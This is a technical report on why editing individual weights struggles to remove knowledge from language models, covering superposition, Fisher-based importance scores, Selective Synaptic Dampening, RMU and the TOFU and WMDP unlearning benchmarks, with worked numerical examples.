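# How superposition limits the removal of knowledge by editing individual parameters

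## Features, shared neurons and the removal of knowledge

A large language model learns many facts and skills from its training text, including some that its developers would rather it lacked, such as private details about a person or laboratory techniques that help in making a pathogen. Retraining the model from scratch without the offending text costs far too much to repeat for every request. Unlearning is a cheaper alternative that changes the finished model so that it no longer has or shows the chosen knowledge. Whether developers can do this by locating the knowledge and removing it depends on how the network stores it, and there is fair evidence that the network does not store each item in a separate place.

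A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and multiplies them by a grid of weights, also called parameters. It then passes the results on, often through a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. A neuron is one output slot of a layer, and its activation is the number that appears there for a particular input. A layer with 1,000 neurons turns each input into a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, with one axis per neuron.

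A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this sentence mentions a dog". Most work in the field takes a feature to be a direction in the space of a layer's activations. If feature 1 has direction w₁ and strength f₁, and so on for the others, the layer's activations are the sum f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …. If a feature's direction runs along the axis of one neuron, that neuron's activation is the strength of the feature. Usually the direction runs at an angle to the axes and involves many neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, treats this picture as an approximation that holds in some settings. Known exceptions include the days of the week, which some models lay out on a circle.

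### Superposition in small networks

A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network can store more features than it has dimensions, and built networks small enough to inspect completely. The input is a list x of made-up features, each of them zero most of the time. The network compresses the list into a shorter one, h = Wx, and is trained to reconstruct the original as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a bias, a learned constant added to each entry of Wᵀh. The columns of W are the feature directions, so W shows how the network arranged them.

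Without the ReLU, the network represents only the most important features, as many as it has dimensions, and drops the rest. With the ReLU, it does the same if the features are dense, meaning often active. If they are sparse, the network with the ReLU represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, in which two on-or-off features share one dimension. The features have opposite signs, so h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means that feature 1 is on, a negative h means that feature 2 is on, and the ReLU separates the two. The scheme fails only when both features are on, because they cancel and both look absent. If each feature is on independently with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly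 and ignoring the other gives an expected squared error of p, so sharing the dimension is better when p is below ½ and worse when p is above it. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without, a tenfold difference.

Five features that share two dimensions interfere with one another. With each feature active on 5 percent of inputs, Elhage and colleagues' network arranged the five directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31 (the cosine of the angle); the rest are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, a plain readout gives 1 for feature 1, but also 0.31 for each of its neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. These false readings are the interference. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. A bias of about −0.45, together with directions about 20 percent longer, cancels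 the positive ones and keeps the true reading at 1.

When features 1 and 3, which are not neighbours, are active together at strength 1, the same readout gives zero for both and 0.45 for feature 2, which is absent. When each feature is active on 5 percent of inputs, two or more of the five coincide on only about 2 percent of inputs, so the network can tolerate such errors. If each feature were active half the time, coincidences would occur on four inputs in five. Superposition therefore makes room for more features only while few are active at once. A network does not always use all of this room. In more recent toy models, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) found that narrow networks drop a group of features entirely even when all features are alike, while wide ones give every feature a direction of appreciable length.

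In a version of the experiment with ten features and five neurons, Elhage and colleagues found that each neuron represented a single feature when the features were dense, but neurons took on several as the features became sparser. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. In a related model, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron seems to represent only one feature to anyone who inspects just its strongest activations, because the other features appear in its weaker ones. This complicates attempts to identify a neuron's function and then edit it.

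### How far this carries over to large models

Results from toy models do not establish what happens inside a language model with billions of weights. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and four years later Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large models as a hypothesis. The features in a toy model are chosen by the researcher, but nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so researchers cannot count them and compare the number with the layer's width.

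Polysemantic neurons, which are common in language models, first led people to suspect superposition, but they are weak evidence for it. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features each have their own neuron, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, and two neurons are enough for two features. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that training a network with spare neurons can also leave several features on one neuron because of its random starting weights.

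Dictionary learning gives better support for superposition. Its usual form, the sparse autoencoder, is a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers at Anthropic used it to extract millions of interpretable directions from the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet, whose layers have far fewer dimensions. *Representational Capacity* (2026) takes this as direct evidence of superposition, since so many directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. The geometry is sound, but it is uncertain whether every learned direction is a feature of the model. Barez and colleagues point out that dictionary learning can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition, and Shi and colleagues document cases in which it splits one feature into several. The Anthropic study, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), makes the more modest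 claim that the toy models show superposition occurs "in at least some situations".

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) measured the overlap between features in real language models. They treated tokens, the words or pieces of words a model can produce, as features, so each feature already had a name. A model's last weight matrix has one row for each token. In four families of open models with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters, more than fifty thousand tokens share a space of at most a few thousand dimensions, so their rows overlap. The average squared overlap shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of dimensions. But random directions would give about the same figure, and they measured only the last matrix, not the intermediate layers.

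Superposition is at least possible in theory. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features that a layer can hold and a linear readout can recover grows exponentially with the layer's width, provided that few are active at a time. The hypothesis seems good enough to reason from, as long as conclusions drawn from it are stated as conditional on it. However, *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) offers evidence that models align the directions of features with related meanings. If so, some of the overlap between features carries information and need not result from crowding.

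### Unlearning and its tests

An unlearning task starts with two datasets. The forget set contains the knowledge to remove, and the retain set contains or represents the knowledge to keep. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, defines the ideal result as a model whose outputs match those of one retrained without the forget set. Collateral damage is any loss of performance on knowledge that was meant to stay. Both forgetting and collateral damage have to be measured, because a method could avoid damage by leaving the model unchanged or remove the target knowledge by ruining the model.

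*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), one of three benchmarks that recur in this literature, contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers first fine-tune a model on all of them (train it a little further) and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (1, 5 or 10 percent). The authors are fictitious, so the original training text contained nothing about them, and a model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors shows what perfect forgetting would look like. The drawback is that the knowledge to be removed is shallow and recent compared with what the model learned in its main training.

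WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests the older, deeper kind of knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with 4,157 multiple-choice questions (later versions have 3,668) on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, chosen to be close to hazardous knowledge without containing it. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25 percent. MMLU is an older multiple-choice exam covering 57 school, university and professional subjects, and researchers usually use it in unlearning studies to check what knowledge the model has kept.

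Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization are standard points of comparison. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the answers in the forget set less probable. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the objective has no stopping point, and continued training damages the model's other knowledge and abilities. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) found that methods built on gradient ascent made models significantly less useful in general on TOFU. Researchers therefore commonly add a second term that rewards good performance on the retain set. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) instead replaces the objective with one that moves the model away from its starting point far more slowly.

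The other method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), works on activations. It picks one layer and fine-tunes the weights of that layer and the two before it to minimize the sum of two penalties. On forget data, the penalty is the squared distance between the layer's activations and a target far from their usual values. On retain data, it is the squared distance between the new activations and those of the original model. In the form now standard, the target is a random direction. Li and colleagues' first version, called CUT, instead used the difference between the model's activations under a prompt describing it as a novice at some hazardous topic and under one describing it as an expert.

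On Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, that first version lowered the biosecurity score from 65.5 to 29.3 percent and the cybersecurity score from 42.9 to 24.9 percent, close to what guessing would give. The overall MMLU score fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent. Scores for college biology and college computer science held up, but those for virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects nearest to the forget set, fell steeply. The overall score hides almost all of this damage because it averages 57 subjects.

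### What an edit can act on

Methods for removing knowledge differ in the unit they change, and this report compares three.

The smallest unit a method can edit is a single weight. Such methods score every weight for its importance to the forget set, often using a measure of the loss's curvature, and then shrink or delete the weights with the highest scores. Li and colleagues tested one of them, Selective Synaptic Dampening, as a baseline on Zephyr-7B. It lowered the model's biosecurity score only from 65.5 to 55.2 percent, while MMLU dropped from 58.5 to 41.5. This is weak evidence, because it covers one method on one model, the researchers were proposing a rival method (though they did search over the baseline's settings), and the two methods differ in more than the unit they edit. Still, we would expect this result if the weights important to the forget set were also used for other things.

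A direction in weight space is a fixed pattern of changes to many weights at once. If all the weights of a model are treated as the coordinates of one point, changing a single weight moves the point along one axis, and changing many in fixed proportions moves it along a slanted line. Task arithmetic, one of the methods in Ren and colleagues' survey, does this for the whole model by subtracting the change that training on some task makes to the weights. Within one weight matrix, a suitable pattern can change the layer's response to one input direction without affecting its response to any direction perpendicular to it. Changing a single weight can do this only if the input direction lies along an axis of the input space.

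The remaining unit is a feature in activation space. The editor finds the feature's direction, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, and suppresses it whenever it appears as the model runs. This leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can run the model without the suppression. Features also still overlap, and as Shi and colleagues note, changing activations along one direction changes the value read for every other feature whose direction overlaps with it.

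The drop in virology scores on Zephyr-7B shows why it is hard to identify what went wrong in a given case. The method may have been too coarse, and a finer edit would have preserved the scores. Perhaps virology and the hazardous material are separate features in overlapping directions, and a wider network would have kept them apart. Or perhaps a model cannot lose the hazardous knowledge without losing virology, because much of what an attacker needs to know is virology. The retain set also contributed, since it consisted of Wikipedia text and did little to protect virology in particular.

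Can developers remove a capability by finding and changing the individual weights that matter most to it, without harming what they want to keep? When they can't, is it because they are editing single weights, because features overlap, or because the knowledge they want to remove is closely related to knowledge they want to keep?

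## How curvature ranks the importance of a parameter

A method that removes a capability by editing single weights needs a score for how much each weight matters to that capability. The usual scores come from work on compressing networks, where researchers looked for weights they could delete with little effect. These scores estimate how much the loss would rise if a weight were set to zero. The loss is the quantity that training reduces, which for a language model is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token.

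### The cost of deleting one weight

Deleting each weight in turn and measuring the loss would take billions of runs on a large model. A second-order expansion estimates all of these costs together. If the weights are a list θ and we change them by a small amount δ, the loss changes by approximately

ΔL ≈ Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss along weight i, and Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which that slope changes as weight j moves. The Hᵢⱼ form a square matrix, the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the loss. At a minimum of the loss, every slope is zero, because otherwise a small step downhill would reduce the loss further. The first sum is therefore zero, and only the second remains.

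Deleting weight i means setting δᵢ = −θᵢ. If all the other weights stay fixed, this raises the loss by about ½Hᵢᵢθᵢ². Optimal Brain Damage (LeCun, Denker and Solla, 1989) uses this estimate as a score and shrinks a network by deleting the weights with the lowest scores. A weight of 0.5 with curvature 8 scores 1, while a weight of 2 with curvature 0.1 scores only 0.2. Deleting the larger weight raises the loss less because the loss is much less sensitive to changes in that weight.

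The score uses only the diagonal of the Hessian, so it leaves out interactions between weights. Suppose two weights both equal 1, with H₁₁ = H₂₂ = 1 and H₁₂ = 0.9. Each scores 0.5, so the predicted increase in loss from deleting both is 1. With the interaction included, the increase is 1.9. If the second weight is −1 instead, the scores are the same, but deleting both raises the loss by only 0.1.

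Optimal Brain Surgeon (Hassibi, Stork and Wolff, 1993) keeps the interactions between weights and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deletion. The smallest increase in loss from setting weight i to zero is then ½θᵢ²/[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ, where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the full Hessian. In the example with two weights of 1, the best response to deleting the first is to raise the second to 1.9, which reduces the increase in loss from 0.5 to 0.095. The loss in this example depends mostly on the sum of the two weights, so either can compensate for nearly all of the other's removal, which their diagonal scores don't measure.

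The full Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has 49 billion billion entries, far too many to store. K-FAC, an approximation explained in a later section, keeps some of the interactions between weights, while the methods below keep only the diagonal. These methods also rely on an expansion that is accurate for small changes, but deleting a weight can be a large change.

### From the Hessian to the Fisher information

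Even the diagonal of the Hessian takes a lot of computation for a large network, because standard training software computes first derivatives efficiently but not second derivatives. The Fisher information needs only first derivatives. Each diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix corresponds to one weight. To compute it, we sample outputs from the model's own predicted probabilities for many inputs, take the derivative of each output's log-probability with respect to the weight, and average the squares of these derivatives. Each off-diagonal entry is the average product of the derivatives for two different weights.

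Squared slopes can replace curvature because probabilities always sum to 1. The second derivative of log p is p″/p − (p′/p)². When we average over outputs drawn from the model, the first term becomes the sum of p″ over all outputs, which is zero because it is the second derivative of the constant 1. The average curvature of −log p therefore equals the average of (p′/p)², the squared slope of log p.

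This identity concerns outputs drawn from the model, while the Hessian of the training loss uses the labels in the data. The two agree if the labels occur with the probabilities the model predicts. They also agree for any labels if the scores that the model converts into probabilities are linear in the weights, as in logistic regression. A well-trained deep network may come close to meeting the first condition, but isn't guaranteed to.

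Unlearning code commonly skips the sampling step and uses the labels in the data, which gives the empirical Fisher, and the result can be very different. For example, suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on a yes-or-no question, and the adjustable weight is the log-odds of "yes". The slope of the log-probability is 0.1 for the answer "yes" and −0.9 for "no". Averaging the squared slopes over answers drawn from the model gives 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, which equals the curvature. The empirical Fisher is 0.01 if the label in the data is always "yes", which is nine times too small, and 0.81 if the label is always "no", which is nine times too large.

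The empirical Fisher is large where the model fits the data badly, whether or not the loss is sharply curved there. This is a problem for unlearning, because a model usually fits memorized examples very well.

### Selective Synaptic Dampening

Compression deletes the weights with low importance scores. Unlearning compares two scores for each weight, because it should delete those that matter a great deal to the forget set and very little to everything else.

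Golatkar, Achille and Soatto made such a comparison in their 2020 method, Fisher Forgetting, which adds random noise to the weights, with more noise where a weight matters more to the forget set relative to the retain set. The noise changes the whole network and can damage it severely. In *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) used Fisher Forgetting to make an image classifier forget rockets, one of its 100 classes. Accuracy on the other classes fell to 1.2 percent, about the level of random guessing, compared with 72.8 percent for a network retrained without the rocket pictures.

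Foster and colleagues' own method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), leaves most weights unchanged and does no training after it edits the rest. It uses two diagonal Fisher values for each weight, F_f on the forget set and F_D on the full training data. SSD selects a weight only if F_f is more than α times F_D, where α is a threshold the user sets. Foster and colleagues rejected the simplest rule, deleting every weight for which F_f is above zero, because most weights have some importance to the forget set and the weights important to the two sets overlap heavily. SSD then multiplies each selected weight by β, the smaller of λF_D/F_f and 1, where the constant λ controls how strongly the selected weights shrink.

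Suppose a weight has a forget importance of 0.08 and a full-data importance of 0.004, with α set to 10 and λ to 1. The ratio is 20, which is above the threshold of 10, so SSD selects the weight. It then multiplies the weight by β = 0.004/0.08 = 0.05, which reduces a weight of 0.6 to 0.03. If the full-data importance were 0.01, the ratio would be 8 and SSD would leave the weight unchanged.

The selection ignores the size of the weight, which Optimal Brain Damage uses. Including it would make no difference, because it cancels when you divide two Optimal Brain Damage scores for the same weight, leaving the ratio of the two curvatures. A more serious consequence of using a ratio is that a weight can be selected even if it does almost nothing for the forget set. A forget importance of 0.000002 and a full-data importance of 0.0000001 also give a ratio of 20, but shrinking that weight removes almost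 no knowledge.

Foster and colleagues introduced β so that SSD would shrink a weight just over the threshold less than one far above it. At the usual settings the difference is small. Every selected weight has a ratio above α, so β is always below λ/α, which is 0.1 at these settings. Each selected weight therefore loses at least 90 percent of its value, so SSD comes close to deleting it.

The ratio also has a ceiling, because the full data include the forget set. If the forget set is a fraction p of the data, F_D is at least p times F_f, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/p. The ratio of 20 in the example is possible only if the forget set is at most 5 percent of the data. With α at 10 and the Fisher values computed exactly, SSD could not select any weight for a forget set of 10 percent. Using the retain set instead of the full data would remove the ceiling, but the retain set changes with every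 request, and Foster and colleagues wanted to compute F_D once and then discard the training data.

SSD assumes that some weights are specialized to the forget set. To support this, Foster and colleagues cite earlier evidence that networks memorize individual training examples and that later layers respond to very specific features. If a network has no such weights, a high α selects nothing that matters, and a low α shrinks weights that the retained knowledge also needs.

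### Results on image classifiers

Foster and colleagues tested SSD on two kinds of image classifier, ResNet18 with 11 million weights and a Vision Transformer with 85 million. They compared each edited network with one retrained without the forget set, measuring accuracy and how often a membership inference attack classified the forgotten images as training data. This kind of attack uses a network's outputs to predict whether an image was in its training set.

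On ResNet18, forgetting rockets reduced accuracy on rockets from 80.9 percent to zero and accuracy on the other 99 classes from 76.3 to 74.5 percent. The attack's success rate fell from 93.4 to 2.2 percent, close to the retrained network's 1.0. SSD changed 1.7 percent of the weights and took two minutes, while retraining took half an hour. Rockets were one of the two classes used to choose α and λ, but the results were equally good for mushrooms, which were not. On the Vision Transformer, forgetting rockets did not reduce accuracy on the other classes.

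SSD was less precise when the forgotten images closely resembled some of the retained ones. One test used SSD to remove sea pictures from one group in a network that sorted images into 20 broad groups. A network retrained without those pictures still put 91.5 percent of them in the right group, because it had learned enough from the other images. After SSD the figure was 75.4 percent, so the edit had removed some general knowledge along with the specific. Foster and colleagues also tested SSD on celebrity faces, which resemble one another much more than rockets resemble mushrooms. They had to raise α to 50 and lower λ to 0.1, and SSD then removed one face at a time with almost no harm to performance on the others.

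A year later, *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2024), by the same researchers, replaced the Fisher information with a measure that needs no labels. A weight's importance is now the average absolute slope of the squared length of the network's output vector with respect to that weight. The selection and shrinking steps stay the same. This loss-free SSD performed about as well as the original, but its results for forgetting rockets depended heavily on α. With α at 1, accuracy on the other classes fell to 16.9 percent. With α between 5 and 25, it stayed near 75 percent and the network forgot rockets completely. At 50, the network still recognized 71.9 percent of rockets. The paper also reports that the original SSD did poorly when ResNet18 had to forget the class "baby", with 44.1 percent accuracy on the other classes, against 73.1 percent for a retrained network.

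Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, found that such failures can depend on chance. SSD itself is deterministic, so researchers had typically run it once, on one trained network, and reported no variation. But the network depends on a training seed, the number that fixes its random starting weights and the order of its training examples. Lanyon and colleagues trained ResNet18 with 75 seeds and applied each unlearning method ten times to every network.

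When networks forgot whole classes, SSD's retained accuracy varied between training seeds with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points (an average variance of 120). For a simple alternative that retrains briefly with random labels on the forget set, the standard deviation was about 0.2 points. SSD's result on one trained network is therefore a poor guide to its result on another. By the paper's calculation, estimating SSD's average retained accuracy to within a two-point interval would take roughly 500 separately trained networks. The spread differed greatly between classes, so SSD may be reliable for some and erratic for others.

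They also found an error in the released SSD code. The Fisher information is an average of squared slopes, but the code averages the slopes over a batch of examples before squaring. For a batch of two examples with slopes of 1 and −1, the average of the squares is 1, but the code computes 0. At a minimum of the loss, slopes cancel over the full training data but need not cancel over the forget set alone, so the error can make a weight look more specialized than it is.

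Correcting the code lowered the variance in retained accuracy only to 93, and the variance in accuracy on the forgotten classes rose from 0.1 to 455, a standard deviation of about 21 points. Lanyon and colleagues kept the α that suited the faulty scores, so searching for a new one might give better results. With corrected code, loss-free SSD was very stable when removing whole classes, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 points in retained accuracy. Since both methods edit individual weights, this difference suggests that SSD's instability comes at least partly from the Fisher scores.

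### Language models

Two later methods use the same comparison of importance but apply it more gently. FILA, from the 2024 paper *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, divides each weight's Fisher information on the forget set by its Fisher information on the retain set. A weight with values of 0.08 and 0.004 gets a ratio of 20, as in SSD. FILA uses these ratios to initialize an adapter, a small trainable addition to a weight matrix, rather than to shrink weights. The adapter starts with the part of the matrix that matters most to the forget set, and ordinary unlearning training then adjusts the adapter. A misleading ratio should therefore do less harm than in SSD, since training can correct for it.

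The other method modifies task arithmetic, which fine-tunes a model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change from the weights. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Cai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the change to each weight by its own factor before subtracting. In one version, the factor is g_f²/(g_f² + g_r²), where g_f and g_r are the slopes of the loss on the forget and retain sets. If the slopes are 3 and 1, this version subtracts 90 percent of the change. Another version uses absolute slopes instead of squares and subtracts 75 percent.

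Cai and colleagues tested both on TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, using the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. One of their measures, extraction strength, is higher when a model can reproduce the rest of an answer after being prompted with less of it. The table gives averages over the three TOFU tasks.

| Model | Forget set, 1B | Retain set, 1B | Forget set, 3B | Retain set, 3B |
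|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.726 | 0.737 | 0.899 | 0.884 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.064 | 0.748 | 0.066 | 0.887 |
| Plain task arithmetic | 0.059 | 0.207 | 0.058 | 0.304 |
| Scaled by absolute slopes | 0.072 | 0.376 | 0.082 | 0.563 |
| Scaled by squared slopes | 0.080 | 0.414 | 0.092 | 0.613 |

Scaling each weight separately doubles what the model keeps but makes forgetting slightly less effective. Even so, the smaller model loses almost half of its memory of authors it should still know. The damage is much smaller on a broader measure of usefulness, where the model scores 0.562 against 0.596 for the retrained model.

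Curvature may explain little of the improvement. Cai and colleagues call the squared version a Fisher approximation, but it squares the average slope over a whole dataset, much as the faulty SSD code does over a batch. The version with absolute slopes, which isn't meant to measure curvature, does nearly as well. Shrinking the whole change by one constant also gave reasonable results when they chose the constant well, although performance was very sensitive to the choice. Part of the improvement may therefore come from subtracting less.

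SSD itself has done poorly on language models. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, applied it to Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. They used only the 522 WMDP biosecurity questions that the unedited model answered correctly in every ordering of the four options, so its starting score was 100 percent. They filtered their MMLU questions the same way. For each method, they reported the setting, among those they tried, that removed the most hazardous knowledge while keeping at least 99 percent of the MMLU score. With SSD, the model still answered 99.4 percent of the biosecurity questions correctly, missing about three. With RMU, it answered 50 percent correctly.

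In the earlier test by Li and colleagues on Zephyr-7B, SSD removed more biosecurity knowledge than in the later test, where it protected general knowledge but removed almost nothing. But it also did a lot of damage, lowering the model's MMLU score by more points than its score on the biosecurity questions. The models and question sets differ, but together the two results fit what we would expect if few weights were specialized to biosecurity.

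This does not show that editing single weights is the cause. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization do not select weights by importance, but in the test by Muhamed and colleagues they also left 99.4 percent and 98.0 percent of the biosecurity answers correct, respectively. A limit of 1 percent on the loss of general knowledge is hard for many methods to meet, though RMU's success does show that some knowledge could be removed within it.

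In a much smaller experiment, reported in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to assign probabilities to colour-shape pairs, then tried to remove single pairs with 18 unlearning methods. After SSD, with α at 10 and λ at 1, their test detected the requested deletion in about 2 percent of trials, the same rate as for the unedited network. This held for networks with 16, 64 and 256 pairs. A threshold of 10 is demanding with 16 pairs, because the ratio cannot exceed 16, but SSD had no detectable effect even with 256 pairs, where the threshold is much easier to meet.

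Another of their methods used diagonal Fisher values to estimate how the weights would change if one pair were removed from the training data. With 16 pairs, the test detected the requested deletion in 63 percent of trials. But for some pairs, it also reported a deletion in about 70 percent of trials where the request was to delete a different pair, so the edit was poorly targeted. Every pair shares its colour and its shape with others, so there is little reason to expect any weight to be specific to one pair. The task is artificial, though, and RMU had no detectable effect on it, although RMU works far better on language models.

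Training can be designed to make the assumption behind SSD true. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained language models so that learning personal details of invented people changed only chosen weights. They found that even a simple unlearning method worked well when confined to those weights. Ordinary training does not assign knowledge to weights in this way, and superposition is a reason to expect many features to depend on the same weights.

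## Why one weight serves many features

Superposition could explain why single-weight editing has done poorly on language models. Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, offer this explanation as a hypothesis: one weight often helps to represent several concepts, so ranking weights by importance cannot isolate the ones behind unwanted knowledge. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

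1. A layer represents more features than it has neurons.
2. Each neuron therefore serves several features, and so does each weight attached to it.
3. Selection methods score weights one at a time.
4. The weights they select for the target therefore also serve features that should stay.
5. Changing those weights therefore damages what should stay.

SSD and similar methods score weights one at a time. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has neurons. The evidence for this in large models is reasonable but indirect. The rest of the argument depends on how features are connected to a weight, how much the important weights overlap in practice, and how much damage a model can tolerate.

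### From shared neurons to shared weights

A neuron can serve many features even if each of its weights serves only one. In the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, h = Wx, where each entry of x is a single feature. The weight in row i and column j of W therefore carries only feature j into neuron i. If five features share a neuron, they reach it through five separate weights.

If we set column j of the input weights to zero and leave the network's readout unchanged, the network no longer receives feature j. The other features keep their directions, and the network recovers them slightly better because feature j no longer interferes with them. Single-weight removal works perfectly here, however many features share the neurons, so these input weights are a misleading test of the argument.

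A layer inside a real model takes an earlier layer's activations as input. If features overlap in those activations, a single input value carries part of many features, and a weight that multiplies that value affects all of them.

Features probably don't line up with individual axes, and crowding is not the only reason. Elhage and colleagues point out that we could apply any invertible transformation to a model's word embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words) and undo it in the weights that follow. The model's outputs would be exactly the same, but every axis of the embedding would mean something different. There is therefore no particular reason for training to line features up with those axes. In a layer with a ReLU, the axes do matter because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which can encourage features to align with them.

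The same transformation would change the importance score of every weight that acts on the embeddings without changing the model's behaviour, so these scores partly reflect an arbitrary choice of axes.

### Two examples on a small matrix

Two small calculations show what goes wrong when we score weights separately. They are illustrations with invented numbers, not models of a real network.

Let M be a 2 by 2 matrix that turns an input vector, the key, into an output vector, the value. The loss for a key k is half the squared distance between Mk and the correct value. An entry in column j multiplies the key's component kⱼ, so the curvature of the loss along that entry is kⱼ², which is the same for both entries in the column.

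In the first example, M stores values for two keys at right angles, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and we want to forget the first. Every squared component is ½, so every entry of M has an importance of ½ for both keys. The ratio of forget importance to retain importance is therefore 1 everywhere, so no threshold on it can separate the keys.

If u is the first key, replacing M with M − (Mu)uᵀ sends u to zero without changing the other key's value. When M is the identity matrix, this edit lowers all four entries by ½, so the ones become ½ and the zeros become −½. Zeroing one column instead would remove half the squared length of each value.

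The interaction between weights distinguishes the two keys. For two weights in the same row, the curvature that links them is the product k₁k₂, which is ½ for the first key and −½ for the second. The diagonal of the curvature matrix loses this sign because it contains only the square of each component. This example has no superposition, since it has only two features in two dimensions. Single-weight scores could therefore fail even if the superposition hypothesis were false, because a rotated set of axes is enough to make the diagonal miss the difference between features.

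The second example does have superposition. M is the identity matrix, and three keys share two dimensions, 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.866) and C = (−0.5, −0.866). We want to forget B and keep A and C.

In the first column, B's curvature is 0.25 and the average for A and C is 0.625, a ratio of 0.4. In the second column, B's curvature is 0.75 and the average for A and C is 0.375, a ratio of 2. A selection rule would therefore pick the second column. The table gives the share of each value's squared length that different edits remove.

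| Edit | A (keep) | B (forget) | C (keep) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero the first column | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Zero the second column | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Remove B's direction | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

Zeroing the second column harms C exactly as much as B. Both keys now produce the same value, (−0.5, 0). B and C have identical squared components and therefore identical scores on every entry, so no threshold or other rule that uses only these scores can treat them differently.

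Removing B's direction, which changes all four entries together, erases B completely and cuts C's loss by two-thirds. A and C still lose 0.25 each because their directions overlap with B's, and they would lose the same amount whichever axes we used.

Importance scores that average over the data also give the least protection to knowledge the model rarely uses. Suppose C appears in only one of every 1,000 retained inputs and A appears in the rest. The average retain curvature of the second column falls to 0.00075, and its ratio rises from 2 to 1,000. Any reasonable threshold would select the column because it looks almost perfectly specialized to B, but zeroing it would still destroy three quarters of C.

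### Sharing in a larger layer

Suppose a layer of 1,000 neurons represents 10,000 features, each spread over 10 neurons. That makes 100,000 links between features and neurons, or 100 features per neuron. The 10 neurons that carry one unwanted feature each carry 99 others, so deleting them removes 990 links to other features. A few of those features are linked to two of the deleted neurons, so the deletion affects about 950 different features.

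These numbers are also invented. In this example, the damage affects many features, but most of them only slightly, because most of the 950 features lose just one of their 10 neurons. If each feature is active on one input in 1,000, about 10 features are active at a time, and on average about one of them will be slightly weaker.

Some of this sharing would occur without superposition, because each feature is spread over several neurons, but superposition multiplies the number of features that share each neuron. With only 1,000 features on the same 1,000 neurons, and 10 neurons per feature as before, each neuron would carry 10 features and the deletion would still affect nearly 90 other features.

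### How much the important weights overlap in trained networks

In *Learning with Unlearning*, Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026) made the most direct measurement of overlap between weights. They used the diagonal Fisher information to score every weight of small image networks twice, once on the data to keep and once on the data to delete. A weight counted as important to a dataset if its score exceeded a cut-off. It belonged to one dataset alone if its score relative to the cut-off was also clearly higher on that dataset than on the other.

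About 90 percent of the weights were important to neither dataset. Only 0.06 percent were important to the deleted data alone, or roughly one in 170 of the weights in use. Contested weights, which were not clearly more important to either dataset, made up 59 to 95 percent of the weights in use, depending on the benchmark.

The exact percentages call for caution because the cut-offs are quantiles, so the researchers chose in advance what fraction of weights would count as important to each dataset. This probably explains why the forget-only share was 0.06 percent on all three benchmarks. Their formula also squares the average slope over a batch of examples, a shortcut also used in the released SSD code. Still, if the two kinds of data used separate weights, far more weights should have been important only to the forget data.

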